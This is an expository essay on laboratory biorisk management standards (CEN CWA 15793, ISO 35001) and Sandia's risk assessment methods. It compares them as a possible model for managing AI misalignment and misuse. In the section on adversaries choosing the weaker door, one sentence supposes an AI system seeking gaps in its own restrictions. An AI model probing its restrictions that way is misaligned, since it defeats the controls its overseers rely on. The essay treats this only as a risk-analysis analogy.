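# Biorisk management standards that combine biosafety and biosecurity, and their use as a model for AI risk management

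## Biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the standards that joined them

Biorisk management is the control of accidental or deliberate harm from the biological materials that laboratories handle and store. Biosafety aims to prevent accidental infections. For example, a technician thawing a tube of virus might drop it, breathe in the spray, fall ill and infect other people. Somebody with access to the room might also steal a vial, which laboratory biosecurity aims to prevent. Both require much of the same information, including what the freezer holds, how dangerous it is and who opens the door.

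Two documents cover biosafety and laboratory biosecurity in one management system. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published CWA 15793 in 2008 and reissued it in 2011. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 35001 in 2019, and that standard is in force today.

### One word for two kinds of harm

CEN's *Laboratory biorisk management* (2011), the reissued CWA 15793, defines biosafety as the containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents and toxins, or their accidental release. It defines biosecurity as the "protection, control and accountability" for these agents and toxins that prevent their loss, theft, misuse or diversion, unauthorized access to them, and their intentional unauthorized release. ISO's *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019) divides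 the two in the same way, but defines them as practices and controls that "reduce the risk" of incidents rather than prevent them. Biosafety covers unintentional exposure or release, and biosecurity covers loss, theft, misuse, diversion or intentional unauthorized release.

Outside laboratories, agricultural and animal health bodies use "biosecurity" to mean measures against invasive species, plant pests and livestock disease. CEN and ISO each added a note to exclude these measures, which is why "laboratory biosecurity" is the clearer term.

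The term "biorisk" covers both biosafety and biosecurity. CEN defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm whose source is a biological agent or toxin. The definition applies whatever the cause of the harm. Causes appear only in a note, which lists accidental release and theft together. The note is inconsistent with the definition because it calls the exposure or theft the source of harm, while the definition says the source is the agent or toxin. ISO's version corrects this by making biological material the source and saying that the harm "can be the consequence of" an accident, a theft or a deliberate release. ISO also defines hazard and threat separately, and in biosecurity it reserves "threat" for people with the motive, means and opportunity to do harm on purpose.

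A laboratory that adopts the term "biorisk" commits itself to assessing the likelihood and consequences of theft as well as accidents, but not to guarding everything of value. ISO's definitions cover only material that contains, or may contain, something harmful. The World Health Organization's *Biorisk management* (2006), which supplied CEN with its definitions of biosafety and biosecurity, applied laboratory biosecurity to "valuable biological materials". These could include vaccine strains, harmless organisms and even extraterrestrial samples, and their value could be economic or historical. The theft of a harmless but irreplaceable culture is therefore a laboratory biosecurity failure under the WHO's definition but not a biorisk under ISO's.

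### What a management system standard is

ISO defines a management system as the set of interacting elements an organization uses to establish policies, objectives and the processes to achieve them. These elements include the organization's structure, roles and responsibilities, planning and operation. A standard for such a system covers how a laboratory decides what it needs, assigns the work and checks whether it was done, rather than specifying equipment such as a safety cabinet or a lock.

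Both documents follow a cycle called Plan-Do-Check-Act. Applied to the freezer, it runs roughly like this:

- **Plan.** The laboratory works out how the stock could infect someone or go missing, and sets objectives for reducing both risks.
- **Do.** It trains the people who use the freezer, keeps an inventory, and puts the chosen controls into operation.
- **Check.** It compares the inventory with the vials, looks into incidents, and audits whether people follow the procedures.
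- **Act.** Managers review the findings and change what did not work, and the next round of planning starts from there.

ISO applies the cycle to the whole system and to each element within it, so training, for example, has its own cycle of planning and correction.

CEN and ISO wrote performance-based requirements. An organization chooses its own procedures for reducing risk, but must show that they are suitable and validated. CEN did not base its agreement on classes of biological agents or laboratory containment levels, although it considered both compatible with the agreement. CEN put the binding requirements in boxes. The notes around them are not binding, and give options as well as recommendations that an organization should consider.

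A laboratory may exclude a requirement that cannot apply to its work, but it must state and justify the exclusion. It may then claim conformity only if the exclusion does not reduce its ability or responsibility to control biorisk. Where part of the agreement conflicts with the law, the laboratory may set that part aside, provided that the legal rule meets or exceeds the intent of that part.

Conformity is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it. A laboratory can use either text privately as a guide, or it can seek certification, in which an independent third party audits its management system and attests that it meets the requirements. Certification does not guarantee that the laboratory will prevent every illness or theft. CEN listed certification among the purposes of its agreement from the start.

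CEN borrowed the form of its agreement from existing management standards. It designed the agreement to fit alongside ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for the environment and OHSAS 18001 for occupational health and safety, and expected organizations with such systems to find "significant synergy" with the new one. The influence of OHSAS 18001 is especially clear. Of the 49 terms that CEN defines, 15 come from it directly or in adapted form, including hazard, risk assessment, audit and corrective action.

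That origin left a bias towards safety. CEN recommends that biorisk management form part of an organization's health, safety and environment policies, but the recommendation does not mention a security policy. The binding text is more balanced, requiring top management to sign a single policy that commits the organization to reducing the risk of unintentional release and to reducing the risk of intentional release "to an acceptable level".

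By 2019 ISO had adopted a common structure for its management system standards, with the same main clauses in the same order. ISO 35001 follows this structure, whereas CEN's agreement had used an older sequence of policy, planning, implementation, checking and review.

| Clause | Heading | Matter in ISO 35001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context of the organization | The laboratory's circumstances, interested parties, scope of the system |
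| 5 | Leadership | Policy, responsibilities, the biorisk management committee and advisor |
| 6 | Planning | Identification of hazards and threats, risk assessment, mitigation, objectives |
| 7 | Support | Resources, worker health, training, personnel reliability, information security |
| 8 | Operation | Maintenance, physical security, inventory, microbiological technique, protective equipment, waste, emergencies, transport |
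| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitoring, internal audit, management review |
| 10 | Improvement | Incidents, nonconformities, corrective action |

In the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, the planning clause corresponds to Plan, the support and operation clauses to Do, and the last two clauses to Check and Act. The standard covers safety and security together rather than in separate chapters. It lists physical security a few lines above protective clothing, and it covers personnel reliability in the same clause as the worker health programme. An organization that already uses ISO 14001 or ISO 45001, the successor to OHSAS 18001, will recognize the headings and can add biorisk to its existing audits and reviews.

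### From WHO guidance to an ISO standard

The WHO's September 2006 guidance introduced "biorisk management" as an overarching approach. It expanded on the laboratory biosecurity material in the 2004 third edition of the WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual*. The guidance advised regulators, laboratory directors and workers, but no one could be certified against it.

CEN Workshop 31, on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, turned the idea into requirements, which appeared in February 2008 as CEN's *Laboratory biorisk management standard* (2008). In a CEN Workshop, the interested parties fund the work, direct it and approve the result, and they can come from anywhere in the world. This workshop had 76 participants from 24 countries and territories, including Argentina, China, Ghana, Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States. The WHO also took part, and another 33 stakeholders commented during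 a public consultation. CEN's national members endorsed the process the workshop followed, but neither they nor CEN's management centre accept accountability for the technical content. Despite its title, the document is a CEN Workshop Agreement, which is a published consensus among those who took part. Such agreements have no regulatory force, and CEN states that they can "in no way" count as official standards.

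In 2011 the workshop's participants reissued the text, renewing it for three years without technical changes. At the request of CEN's national members, they replaced the word "standard" with "CWA" or "Agreement" where appropriate and removed it from the title, to reflect the document's status as a workshop agreement. CEN added CWA 16335, on the competence of biosafety professionals, in 2011 and CWA 16393, a guide to implementing the main agreement, in 2012.

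CWA 15793 had been renewed for only three years, and in 2014 an ISO working group began work on a successor. The group belonged to technical committee ISO/TC 212, which covered clinical laboratory testing and in vitro diagnostics. An early ISO project numbered 35001, *Laboratory biorisk management system*, had a scope statement copied so closely from CWA 15793 that it still referred to "This CWA". ISO deleted that project in May 2016. The standard it published in November 2019 is still based mainly on CWA 15793, according to *New Business Proposal* (Brodsky, Gribble and Gambill, 2019), a set of slides that specialists at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States prepared for the working group. The group also aimed for consistency with ISO 14001 and ISO 45001. It had originally planned an annex on implementation but put it off for lack of time.

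Unlike CWA 15793, ISO 35001 is a formal International Standard, which national bodies can adopt as their own. Estonia did so in 2020 without altering the text. The standard is still voluntary. It applies to any organization that works with, stores, transports or disposes of hazardous biological materials, but it does not cover laboratories that test food or feedstuffs for microorganisms and toxins, or the risks of genetically modified crops in agriculture. A speaker at a workshop for laboratory staff and regulators from East and Central Africa called it the first ISO standard to address biosafety and biosecurity risks in laboratories at the management system level (EU CBRN Centres of Excellence, 2025).

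Sources disagree about the status of the older CEN agreement. Brodsky and colleagues described it as expired in 2019. Estonia's catalogue lists the agreement and its implementation guide as withdrawn on October 2, 2023, while the British catalogue still lists the 2011 text as current. The operative document for laboratories is ISO 35001.

In February 2024 ISO amended ISO 35001 for the first time, adding two statements on climate change. Organizations must now consider whether climate change affects their ability to achieve the purpose of their management system. After its London Declaration on climate change, ISO had resolved to add the statements to a number of its existing management system standards and to all new ones. ISO 35001 was amended because it is a management system standard, not for any reason specific to pathogens.

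The missing guidance took far longer. Gribble and Gambill (2020), in *WG5 Augmentation & ISO 35001 Implementation Guidance*, told the working group that by August 2020 Sandia had compared the standard with the old CEN guide to find gaps and had received one completed set of comments. The group was also seeking members from developing countries, and had 30 nominations from 25 countries. ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026), numbered ISO/TS 7446, appeared in January 2026. It adds no requirements but runs to 139 pages, against 26 for ISO 35001. Performance-based requirements are short because they leave the method open, so separate guidance has to explain what an adequate method might look like. According to the entry for the draft guidance, management systems built on risk assessment were "relatively new to laboratories",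 and global use of the standard called for details on how to conform.

ISO is revising ISO 35001. The 2019 edition has been at stage 90.92, "International Standard to be revised", since November 28, 2025, and stays in force while the committee works on a replacement. ISO lists the second edition at stage 20.00, a newly registered project, with committee drafting, international comment and approval still ahead. Its stated scope is so far identical to that of the 2019 edition. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, reports that the working group held its kickoff meeting on March 20, 2026, and expects publication no later than November 2028. That would be three years after registration, which Brodsky and colleagues described as ISO's default timetable.

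### Why the drafters joined the two aims

The WHO gave the fullest reasons for combining biosafety and biosecurity, beginning with laboratory accidents. Laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS in 2003 and 2004. Demand for biosafety guidance rose around the world, and in 2005 the World Health Assembly passed a resolution on laboratory biosafety. The WHO's 2006 guidance was meant to balance long-established concerns about biosafety with newer ones about security.

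The World Health Organization used smallpox to explain why security belonged there. The disease had been eradicated, but two laboratories still held the virus, and its release, whether accidental or deliberate, would endanger the whole world. The WHO was already inspecting both sites for biosafety and laboratory biosecurity. It expected poliovirus stocks to raise the same problem once polio was eradicated. These cases support a joint approach because the same small collection could cause a catastrophe through either an accident or a deliberate release.

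The WHO claimed much less for its other example, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. It conceded that laboratory biosecurity measures might not have stopped the letters, but good records of research and access might have helped to clear laboratories and people of suspicion afterwards. This is a reason to keep records, but it is weak evidence that a management system would deter a determined attacker.

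The WHO's account of causes is more persuasive. It listed failings such as incomplete record-keeping, poor accountability, inadequate facilities and disregard for codes of conduct, and suggested that they may lie behind infections, lost material and possibly even deliberate misbehaviour. If that is right, a laboratory that repairs its record-keeping improves both biosafety and biosecurity. The claim is plausible and, with the WHO's hedges, hard to dispute. It fits carelessness and insider misconduct better than burglary, because poor records do not cause break-ins, though a laboratory with good records could tell what was stolen.

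CEN's drafters gave mostly organizational reasons for the standard. They wrote that a management system lets an institution identify, monitor and control the biosafety and biosecurity aspects of its work, and fits with the systems it already has. ISO's drafters said much the same. These reasons support managing each aim systematically, but they don't settle whether one system should cover both. A laboratory could run one Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle for accidents in its safety office and another for theft in its security office. ISO's definition allows a management system to address one discipline or several. The overlap in materials, people and causes favours a single system, but it may be larger in some laboratories than in others. The WHO wrote of "commonalities and conflicts" between the two aims.

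The preference for goals over detailed rules came separately, from what the WHO saw as a worldwide move towards setting performance expectations and leaving each facility to prove that it met them. In 2006 the WHO called this approach "very successful", but neither CEN nor ISO had yet published requirements for a combined system, so the WHO could not have been judging how such systems perform. The drafters had good reasons to expect that merging biosafety and biosecurity would help, but no results yet to show that it did. When CEN and ISO introduced their texts, neither compared laboratories that merged the two with laboratories that kept them apart.

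Developers of AI systems face a similar pair of dangers. An AI system may pursue goals that its developers and users did not intend (misalignment), and a person may steal it or deliberately use it to cause harm. Should developers manage both dangers under one management system, as these standards have laboratories do, manage them separately, or combine only part of the work?

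## One risk assessment for accidents and for theft or misuse

A laboratory that follows CEN's agreement or ISO 35001 has to assess its risks before it chooses controls. The same assessment covers accidents and theft, so a mistake in it affects the laboratory's choice of training, locks and protective equipment. CEN took most of the method from workplace safety, where nobody is trying to cause harm, and it works well for spills and needle injuries. Theft is harder to assess because a thief can study the laboratory's precautions and look for a way around them.

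### The assessment in CEN's agreement

CEN wrote very little binding text on risk assessment. A laboratory must define the scope, nature and timing of its approach so that it assesses risks before something goes wrong. It must identify and document the hazards of proposed work, use suitable methods to assess and record the risks, and assign people and deadlines to the resulting actions. Nearly all the practical detail is in the notes, including a flow chart offered as one possible framework.

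The notes list eight occasions for a new or revised assessment: new or changed work, building alterations, unplanned staffing changes, new procedures, unexpected events, breaches of rules or new legislation, emergency planning, and the regular management review. Most of these are changes in the laboratory's own work, and none is a change in who might want to steal from it, although a burglary at a neighbouring institute could count as an unexpected event. The *Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Technical Guidance Document*, which Sandia National Laboratories wrote with the International Federation of Biosafety Associations, has a similar list but adds thefts, security violations and changes in the local or national threat environment.

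The flow chart starts with a description of the work. For the freezer in the earlier example, the description might be that a technician thaws a tube of virus, grows the virus in culture and puts new vials back. Assessors can then ask what might go wrong at each step. This helps less with theft, because someone could empty the freezer on a Sunday, when no work is going on.

Next, the assessors identify hazards. CEN's examples are a physical situation such as a fire, an activity such as pipetting, and a material such as a pathogen or an asphyxiating gas. None involves a person who means harm. CEN recommends drawing on the group's experience, outside expertise, earlier assessments, records of accidents and incidents, data on the organisms, facility drawings and written procedures. Some of these, especially the drawings, would help in assessing the risk of a break-in, but the list includes no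 police information or study of likely thieves. CEN also suggests involving the whole work team. This is good advice for accidents, since the people at the bench know where things go wrong, but a member of the team may be the thief, and the exercise would show that person where the laboratory is weakest.

The assessors then judge how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. They may do this in words, with scores or with full calculations. CEN suggests a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and consequence along the other, divided into high, moderate and low zones. The laboratory should define the categories and say which levels of risk it will accept.

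If the risk is acceptable, the work goes ahead and the laboratory monitors its controls. If it isn't, the laboratory draws up a plan that names the people responsible, the resources, the timetable and the way it will check compliance. CEN's notes recommend choosing controls from a hierarchy:

1. Eliminate the work.
2. Substitute another organism or activity.
3. Isolate the hazard.
4. Use engineering controls.
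5. Use administrative controls.
6. Rely on personal protective equipment.

Once the controls are in place, the assessors look at the remaining risk and decide whether the laboratory needs more controls. In the flow chart, this review can end with revising the plan or closing the project. Closing a project ends the technician's exposure, but the risk of theft remains unless the laboratory also destroys the stock or moves it somewhere safer.

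### A formula from safety

The method came from safety management, as CEN's definitions show. CEN defined risk as probability combined with severity, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. It took both ideas from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises drafters on how to deal with safety in standards. It took "hazard", "hazard identification" and "risk assessment" from OHSAS 18001. CEN did not give a source for its hierarchy of controls, but safety managers in many industries use the same ranking. The last step in the hierarchy, protective equipment, suits safety management because gloves and a respirator protect a technician from infection, but they don't stop a thief.

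The formula can describe a theft, which has a probability and a severity like any other harmful event, but the probability is difficult to estimate. For accidents, researchers can sometimes measure it. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with fluorescent tracers that found between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending partly on the operator's experience. A laboratory could use figures like these to estimate how often its staff will make a mistake, and the estimate would still be useful a month later. The probability of theft depends on who wants the material, what they know and which precautions they expect to face, all of which may change if the laboratory installs a better lock.

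### From hazard to threat

The World Health Organization's 2006 guidance defined "threat" as the likelihood of an adverse event that expresses an intention to do harm. CEN drew on that guidance but left "threat" out of its list of terms. A careful assessor could still list theft as a hazard, because the definition of hazard covers any "source, situation, or act" that could cause harm. But CEN gave no examples of this kind and no questions to ask about the thief.

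ISO changed both the definitions and the name of the first step:

| Term | CEN's agreement | ISO 35001 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | "Effect of uncertainty", often expressed as consequences combined with likelihood |
| Hazard | A source, situation or act that could cause harm | A source or situation that could cause harm |
| Threat | No entry | A potential cause of an incident; in biosecurity, people with the motive, means and opportunity to cause harm intentionally |
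| First step | Hazard identification | Hazard and/or threat identification and analysis |

ISO took the main definition of threat from ISO 28002, a standard on the resilience of supply chains, and added its own note about people. The main definition is broad enough to include a power cut. The note narrows it to people, so the assessor has three things to find out about each suspect. ISO also removed "act" from the definition of hazard, which separates the two terms more clearly, with the virus as the hazard and the person who wants to steal it as the threat.

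This fills the most obvious gap in CEN's text, because a list of pathogens and dangerous procedures no longer looks like a complete first step. It is harder to establish how much more ISO requires, because ISO sells the full standard and the free preview gives only the headings of the planning clause, not its wording. The headings don't show whether "and/or" means that a laboratory must look for both hazards and threats wherever both exist, or that it may choose between them. A single heading, "Risk assessment", then covers both hazards and threats.

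Garbuglia and colleagues write that, under those headings, a laboratory first identifies every biological hazard or threat that could lead to an incident. It then works out how each could cause harm and scores the risk, often with a probabilistic model. If that is right, hazards and threats go through the same scoring. But their account of the standard is not reliable in every detail. For example, they attribute a register of incidents to clause 6.4, but the planning clause ends at 6.2 in ISO's own table of contents.

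The new definition does not settle how to estimate the likelihood of a deliberate act. Assessors can sensibly ask about motive, means and opportunity, but opportunity depends on the laboratory's defences, which the assessment is supposed to help the laboratory choose. If assessors score opportunity only once, at the start, the score will soon be out of date because the defences will have changed.

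### An assessment built around an adversary

Sandia's guidance describes how a laboratory could assess people as well as pathogens in five steps. The laboratory defines the situation, defines the risks, characterizes them, decides whether they are acceptable, and puts controls in place if they aren't. It goes through these steps once for biosafety and again for biosecurity, collecting different information each time.

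| | Biosafety assessment | Biosecurity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Biological agents, the people and animals they could infect, and the work | Assets, adversaries and the facility's security |
| Typical risk | A technician inhales droplets of virus | An employee steals a culture to make someone ill |
| Likelihood | Exposure to the agent and infection by it | An adversary chooses the asset and succeeds in taking or destroying it |
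| Consequence | Disease after the exposure | Loss, destruction or malicious use of the asset |

The biosecurity assessment begins with assets, meaning anything of value to the institution or to an adversary, such as pathogens, equipment, research data and the institution's reputation. This scope is broader than biorisk as the standards define it, since it includes the theft of equipment such as a refrigerator. Sandia National Laboratories advises assessors to leave out unrealistic cases and assets of little concern, such as harmless organisms that anyone could find in nature.

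The assessors then identify possible adversaries, such as rival researchers, criminals looking for something to sell, disgruntled employees, terrorists and animal rights activists. They record each adversary's motives, means and opportunities, and whether they already have authorized access. Assessing real people or groups works best, and the local police may be able to name some. If nobody has such information, the assessors can reasonably invent a set of adversaries that covers the plausible range, but their likelihood estimates will then be informed guesses.

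The assessors next look for vulnerabilities in physical security, staff reliability, control of materials, information security and transport. They ask, for example, whether the freezer is locked, whether anyone could tell if it had been opened, who has access to the room, and who needs it. They use the answers to judge how likely a particular adversary is to succeed. Finally, they consider the consequences for health, the economy, public confidence and the institution if the adversary takes the asset and perhaps uses it.

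In one of Sandia's examples, a technician at a regional diagnostic laboratory that holds only animal tissue might steal a sample to make other people ill. Animal tissue is a less attractive target than a culture of a known human pathogen, and in a small laboratory where colleagues know each other well, the theft would probably fail. High staff turnover makes success more likely, so Sandia rates the likelihood in such a laboratory as moderate to low. But the sample might be brain tissue from a dog with suspected rabies, so the consequences are high and the overall risk is moderate to high. Sandia's biosafety assessment of a similar laboratory rates the risk of infection as moderate to low for a technician who uses a simple kit to test a sample for a food-borne pathogen. That rating is based on different facts and doesn't consider staff turnover, though turnover might well affect how carefully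 people work.

Sandia had already turned the biosecurity method into software, a program called BioRAM 2.0 that assesses the risk of biological agents being stolen (Sandia National Laboratories, 2007). Users score the agents, the adversaries and the facility's weaknesses on a series of criteria, and the program weights and combines the scores. The weights differ depending on whether the adversary is a lone insider, a lone outsider, a large group of outsiders, or an insider working with an outsider. The program produces one result for the likelihood of theft, called "threat potential", and another for the consequences of an attack with the stolen agent. Both run from zero to four, and the user can plot them on a chart.

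In the program, an agent's consequence score generally stays the same no matter who steals it. The later guidance is better on this point because it makes the consequences depend partly on the thief's intent. Someone might steal the same vial to publish a rival's data before the rival does or to infect a spouse.

### Why Sandia built two models

Sandia has long promoted biosafety and biosecurity as parts of one programme, but it didn't build a single risk assessment model for both. *Biorisk Assessment* (Cook, 2011), a Sandia course for the African Biosafety Association, defined biorisk as "the integration of biosafety and biosecurity" but taught a separate model for each.

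BioRAM has separate safety and security models partly for historical reasons. It began as a model of theft, which Sandia developed with internal research money. *Biosafety Risk Assessment Methodology LDRD* (Caskey, 2008) presented the safety model as a separate project, meant partly to help laboratory users, managers and the public understand that a containment facility never has zero risk. Sandia then worked on *Biosafety Risk Assessment Methodology* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2010) with partners including public health institutes in Canada, Japan and Denmark. The security tool had different sponsors. *BioRAM Security User Guide* (Caskey, Astuto Gribble and colleagues) credits later updates to Sandia, the US programme that regulates dangerous pathogens, and the State Department's Biosecurity Engagement Program. Two projects with different partners and sponsors could easily have produced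 two models even if one would have been enough.

But history can't explain why Sandia kept the assessments separate in a single guide that covered both, when it could have merged them. Sandia wrote that separate assessments were "still necessary" because their objectives differ. It advised laboratories to review the two sets of results independently and then manage the resulting controls together.

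Cook illustrated the difference with a tiger. His students listed what affects the risk of a tiger attack, such as whether the tiger is hungry and whether it is behind a fence. He then asked how the factors would change if the risk were theft. The fence still matters, but now it has to keep people out. A tame cub is less dangerous to its keeper and may be easier to steal.

A pathogen's safety and security risks can also differ. In another set of slides, Sandia National Laboratories bases the safety assessment of an agent on the available treatments and vaccines, how common the disease is in the region, and its economic impact. The security assessment considers how hard it would be to acquire the agent, produce enough of it in a suitable form and spread it. An agent that infects laboratory workers easily but dies quickly outside the body could score high for safety risk and low for security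 risk. Averaging the two scores would hide both the high safety risk and the low security risk.

The guidance also contains an exercise in which a laboratory grows SARS virus in volumes of about 15 litres for a vaccine study. One of the seven people who work there is pregnant, and another has become irrational and aggressive after losing an expected promotion. The freezers have locks, but staff do not usually use them. In assessing the biosafety risks, Sandia counts the pregnancy as a reason for special care and rates the risk of inhaling the virus as high because nobody wears a respirator. It does not consider the angry colleague in those ratings, although a security assessor would probably start with that person.

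CEN's text can be read as allowing this division. It requires the head of the scientific programme to ensure that "laboratory biosafety and laboratory biosecurity risk assessments" take place, which could describe two assessments at least as well as one. Other organizations have written tools for security alone. The *Laboratory Biosecurity Risk Assessment Tool*, from the US Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), produces a list of scenarios, weaknesses and possible remedies, and lets a laboratory concentrate on one type of asset or adversary if a full assessment would take too long. The standards therefore combine safety and security less fully than the word "biorisk" suggests, since a laboratory can run one process, with shared records and a shared decision at the end, and still analyse accidents and thefts separately.

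A laboratory must also compare safety risks with security risks, because it has one budget and at some point must choose between a respirator programme and a better lock. Cook asked his class to discuss how to balance safety against security, but did not supply a formula. Sandia's two models both score risks from zero to four, but they use different criteria and weights, and nothing in them makes a three for the likelihood of infection equal to a three for the likelihood of theft.

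### What risk matrices can get wrong

The risk matrix that CEN suggested puts every risk in a coloured cell, which can make risks look easier to compare than they are. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known criticism of such matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends matrices, summarizes its main points. A typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When frequent events tend to be mild and severe events tend to be rare, ranking the risks at random can be better than using the matrix, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains.

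Suppose, for example, a laboratory rates the probability and severity of each risk from 0 to 1, and calls scores above 0.5 "high" and all others "low". A risk is high overall if both scores are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| Risk (illustrative) | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle injury with a mild agent | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | Medium |
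| Infection while growing virus | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Low |
| Theft of a dangerous stock | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | Medium |

The infection is at least twice as large a risk as either of the others, but it gets the lowest rating. More categories would make such errors smaller but would not remove them, because two risks on either side of a category boundary can still be ranked in the wrong order.

This problem matters particularly for a combined assessment. Eight to Late notes that a mix of frequent, minor risks and rare, severe ones is common, and a laboratory that puts needle injuries and pathogen thefts on one grid is likely to create that mix. Separate grids would remove one source of the problem but not solve it, because accidents also range from trivial to catastrophic.

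In his reply to Cox, Julian Talbot accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He values them for getting timely results from a workshop and for presenting complicated information. He also objects that Cox's paper tested matrices with poorly defined scales. He argues that its one table of consequences was a bad example, and that the paper grouped probabilities into bands instead of describing what each level of likelihood meant. Clear definitions do help, particularly when several people have to agree on a rating, but they don't answer the criticism about ranking. The three risks in the table above have exact numbers, and the matrix still puts them in the wrong order.

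A stronger defence is that laboratories often have nothing better. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which is critical of matrices, reports that people recommend them especially where there is little or no data. Most assessments of theft are in that position. A laboratory can reasonably use a matrix to start discussion and to separate trivial risks from serious ones, but it should not use one to decide between a "medium" accident and a "medium" theft. For that, the assessors need to go back to the reasons behind each rating.

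### When the thief can choose

Security analysts often calculate risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat is the chance that someone attacks, vulnerability is the chance that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage that follows. BioRAM uses much the same factors, but it combines weighted scores instead of multiplying three numbers.

Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that this formula, which is used to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure against terrorists, can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk the most. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports that his alternative is a model with two levels, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that works best after that response.

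An example shows why the order matters. Suppose a pathogen store has two doors. An intruder who tries the first door gets in with probability 0.3, and one who tries the second gets in with probability 0.1. The laboratory strengthens the first door, which cuts that door's probability to 0.05, and later spends more to reduce it to 0.01.

| | First door | Second door | Success if intruders choose at random | Success if intruders choose the weaker door |
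|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any spending | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After the first improvement | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| After the further spending | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.10 |

If intruders choose a door at random, their chance of success is the average of the figures for the two doors, and each improvement lowers it. If they choose the weaker door, their chance of success is the larger of the two figures. The first improvement is then worth more than it seemed, because it cuts that chance from 0.30 to 0.10. The further spending does not lower it any more, because every intruder now uses the second door.

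Suppose that the laboratory had spent the later money on the second door and gained the same reduction of 0.04. The figures for the two doors would then be 0.05 and 0.06. The result would still be 0.055 against intruders who choose a door at random, but it would be 0.06 instead of 0.10 against intruders who pick the weaker door. An assessor who assumes random choice would see no difference between the two purchases.

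The three-part formula gives the results in the random column if the assessor keeps half of the threat on each door. This treats break-ins as random, like equipment failures, although burglars can choose the weaker door. The formula gives the right answer if the assessor moves the whole threat to the second door once the first becomes stronger, but that requires predicting what the intruder will do, which is the step Cox wanted to add. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that looks for gaps in its own restrictions.

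Ezell and colleagues considered the formula a useful way to allocate money for defence. Sandia National Laboratories lists their 2010 article on terrorism risk as a resource for quantitative assessment. Ezell also complained that critics relied on toy examples and had not proved that their own methods would work on real problems. The two-door store is a toy example that shows the formula can misdirect money, but it can't show how often this happens in practice or how much it costs.

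The example also assumes that intruders know which door is weaker, as insiders are most likely to. If only half of them know and the rest choose at random, the further spending on the first door lowers their overall chance of success from 0.0875 to 0.0775, while spending on the second door would lower it to 0.0575. A laboratory that keeps its security arrangements confidential therefore gets some value from improvements that would be useless against a well-informed thief.

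Sandia's method only partly deals with this. Sandia rightly tells assessors to look for the routes an adversary could exploit, but it also offers a general rule that the more positive answers a laboratory can give about its security, the less likely an adversary is to succeed. Counting answers this way lets excellent locks make up for careless transport, even though a thief could steal the material in transit. But Sandia also requires a new assessment after the laboratory puts its controls in place, and CEN recommends a similar review. A small laboratory could use that review to get most of the benefit of Cox's approach without building a mathematical model. After each improvement, its staff would ask which route is now easiest for each kind of intruder and spend the next money on securing it.

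## Who is responsible, and how staff are both trusted and screened

A laboratory needs someone to decide which door to strengthen next, and it may need someone to stop work in the meantime. CEN lists nine roles in its agreement, six of which matter for most decisions about risk. It also asks laboratories to encourage staff to admit mistakes and to keep out staff they can't trust, and these two aims can conflict.

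### Who decides, who advises and who can stop work

Suppose a scientist wants to grow a virus in much larger volumes. The scientific manager, often a head of department or principal investigator, must make sure that somebody assesses the risks of accidents and theft. The biorisk management advisor checks whether the assessors have missed anything, and the security manager tells them how someone might steal the larger stock. The biorisk management committee then reviews the proposal. If the work goes ahead, a senior manager provides the staff and equipment, while top management, such as a director general, remains responsible for the whole system.

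Some of these duties are binding and others appear only in the notes:

| Role | What CEN requires | What the notes add |
|---|---|---|
| Top management | Takes ultimate responsibility, defines who has what authority, provides resources | May delegate tasks to competent people with adequate resources |
| Senior manager | Oversees the system, reports to top management, arranges reviews and audits | Should be able to allocate resources independently of the research programme |
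| Committee | Acts as an independent review group with a senior chair, follows its actions through to completion | Should approve new work, protocols and risk assessments |
| Advisor | Gives advice, reports to the senior manager, is independent of the research, has authority to stop work | Should have direct access to top management when necessary |
| Scientific manager | Supervises workers, ensures that authorizations and both kinds of risk assessment are in place | Runs the controls from day to day |
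| Security manager | Holds a designated post, with duties that depend on the rest of the agreement | Should contribute to risk assessments and put proportionate security measures in place |

The committee has less formal power than the example suggests, because the standard only recommends that it have a role in approving new work. A laboratory must set criteria for work that needs prior approval, but it can choose who gives that approval. A director who personally approved every project after hearing from the committee could still conform to the standard.

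CEN describes the advisor's role as normally advisory and leaves responsibility for managing biorisk with the people who run the research. But the advisor is the only person the binding text explicitly authorizes to stop work. This authority is useful because the advisor is independent, reporting to the senior manager rather than to a principal investigator whose deadline is a reason to finish an experiment despite a faulty safety cabinet. In a small laboratory one person may hold several roles, but a scientist who advised on her own project would not be independent of it, so the laboratory may need an outside advisor.

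The notes recommend that ordinary workers also have authority to stop work if they notice unsafe or insecure conditions. CEN does not say who may restart it. If the senior manager can overrule the advisor within the hour, the advisor has little authority, so a laboratory should decide who may restart work before any stoppage occurs.

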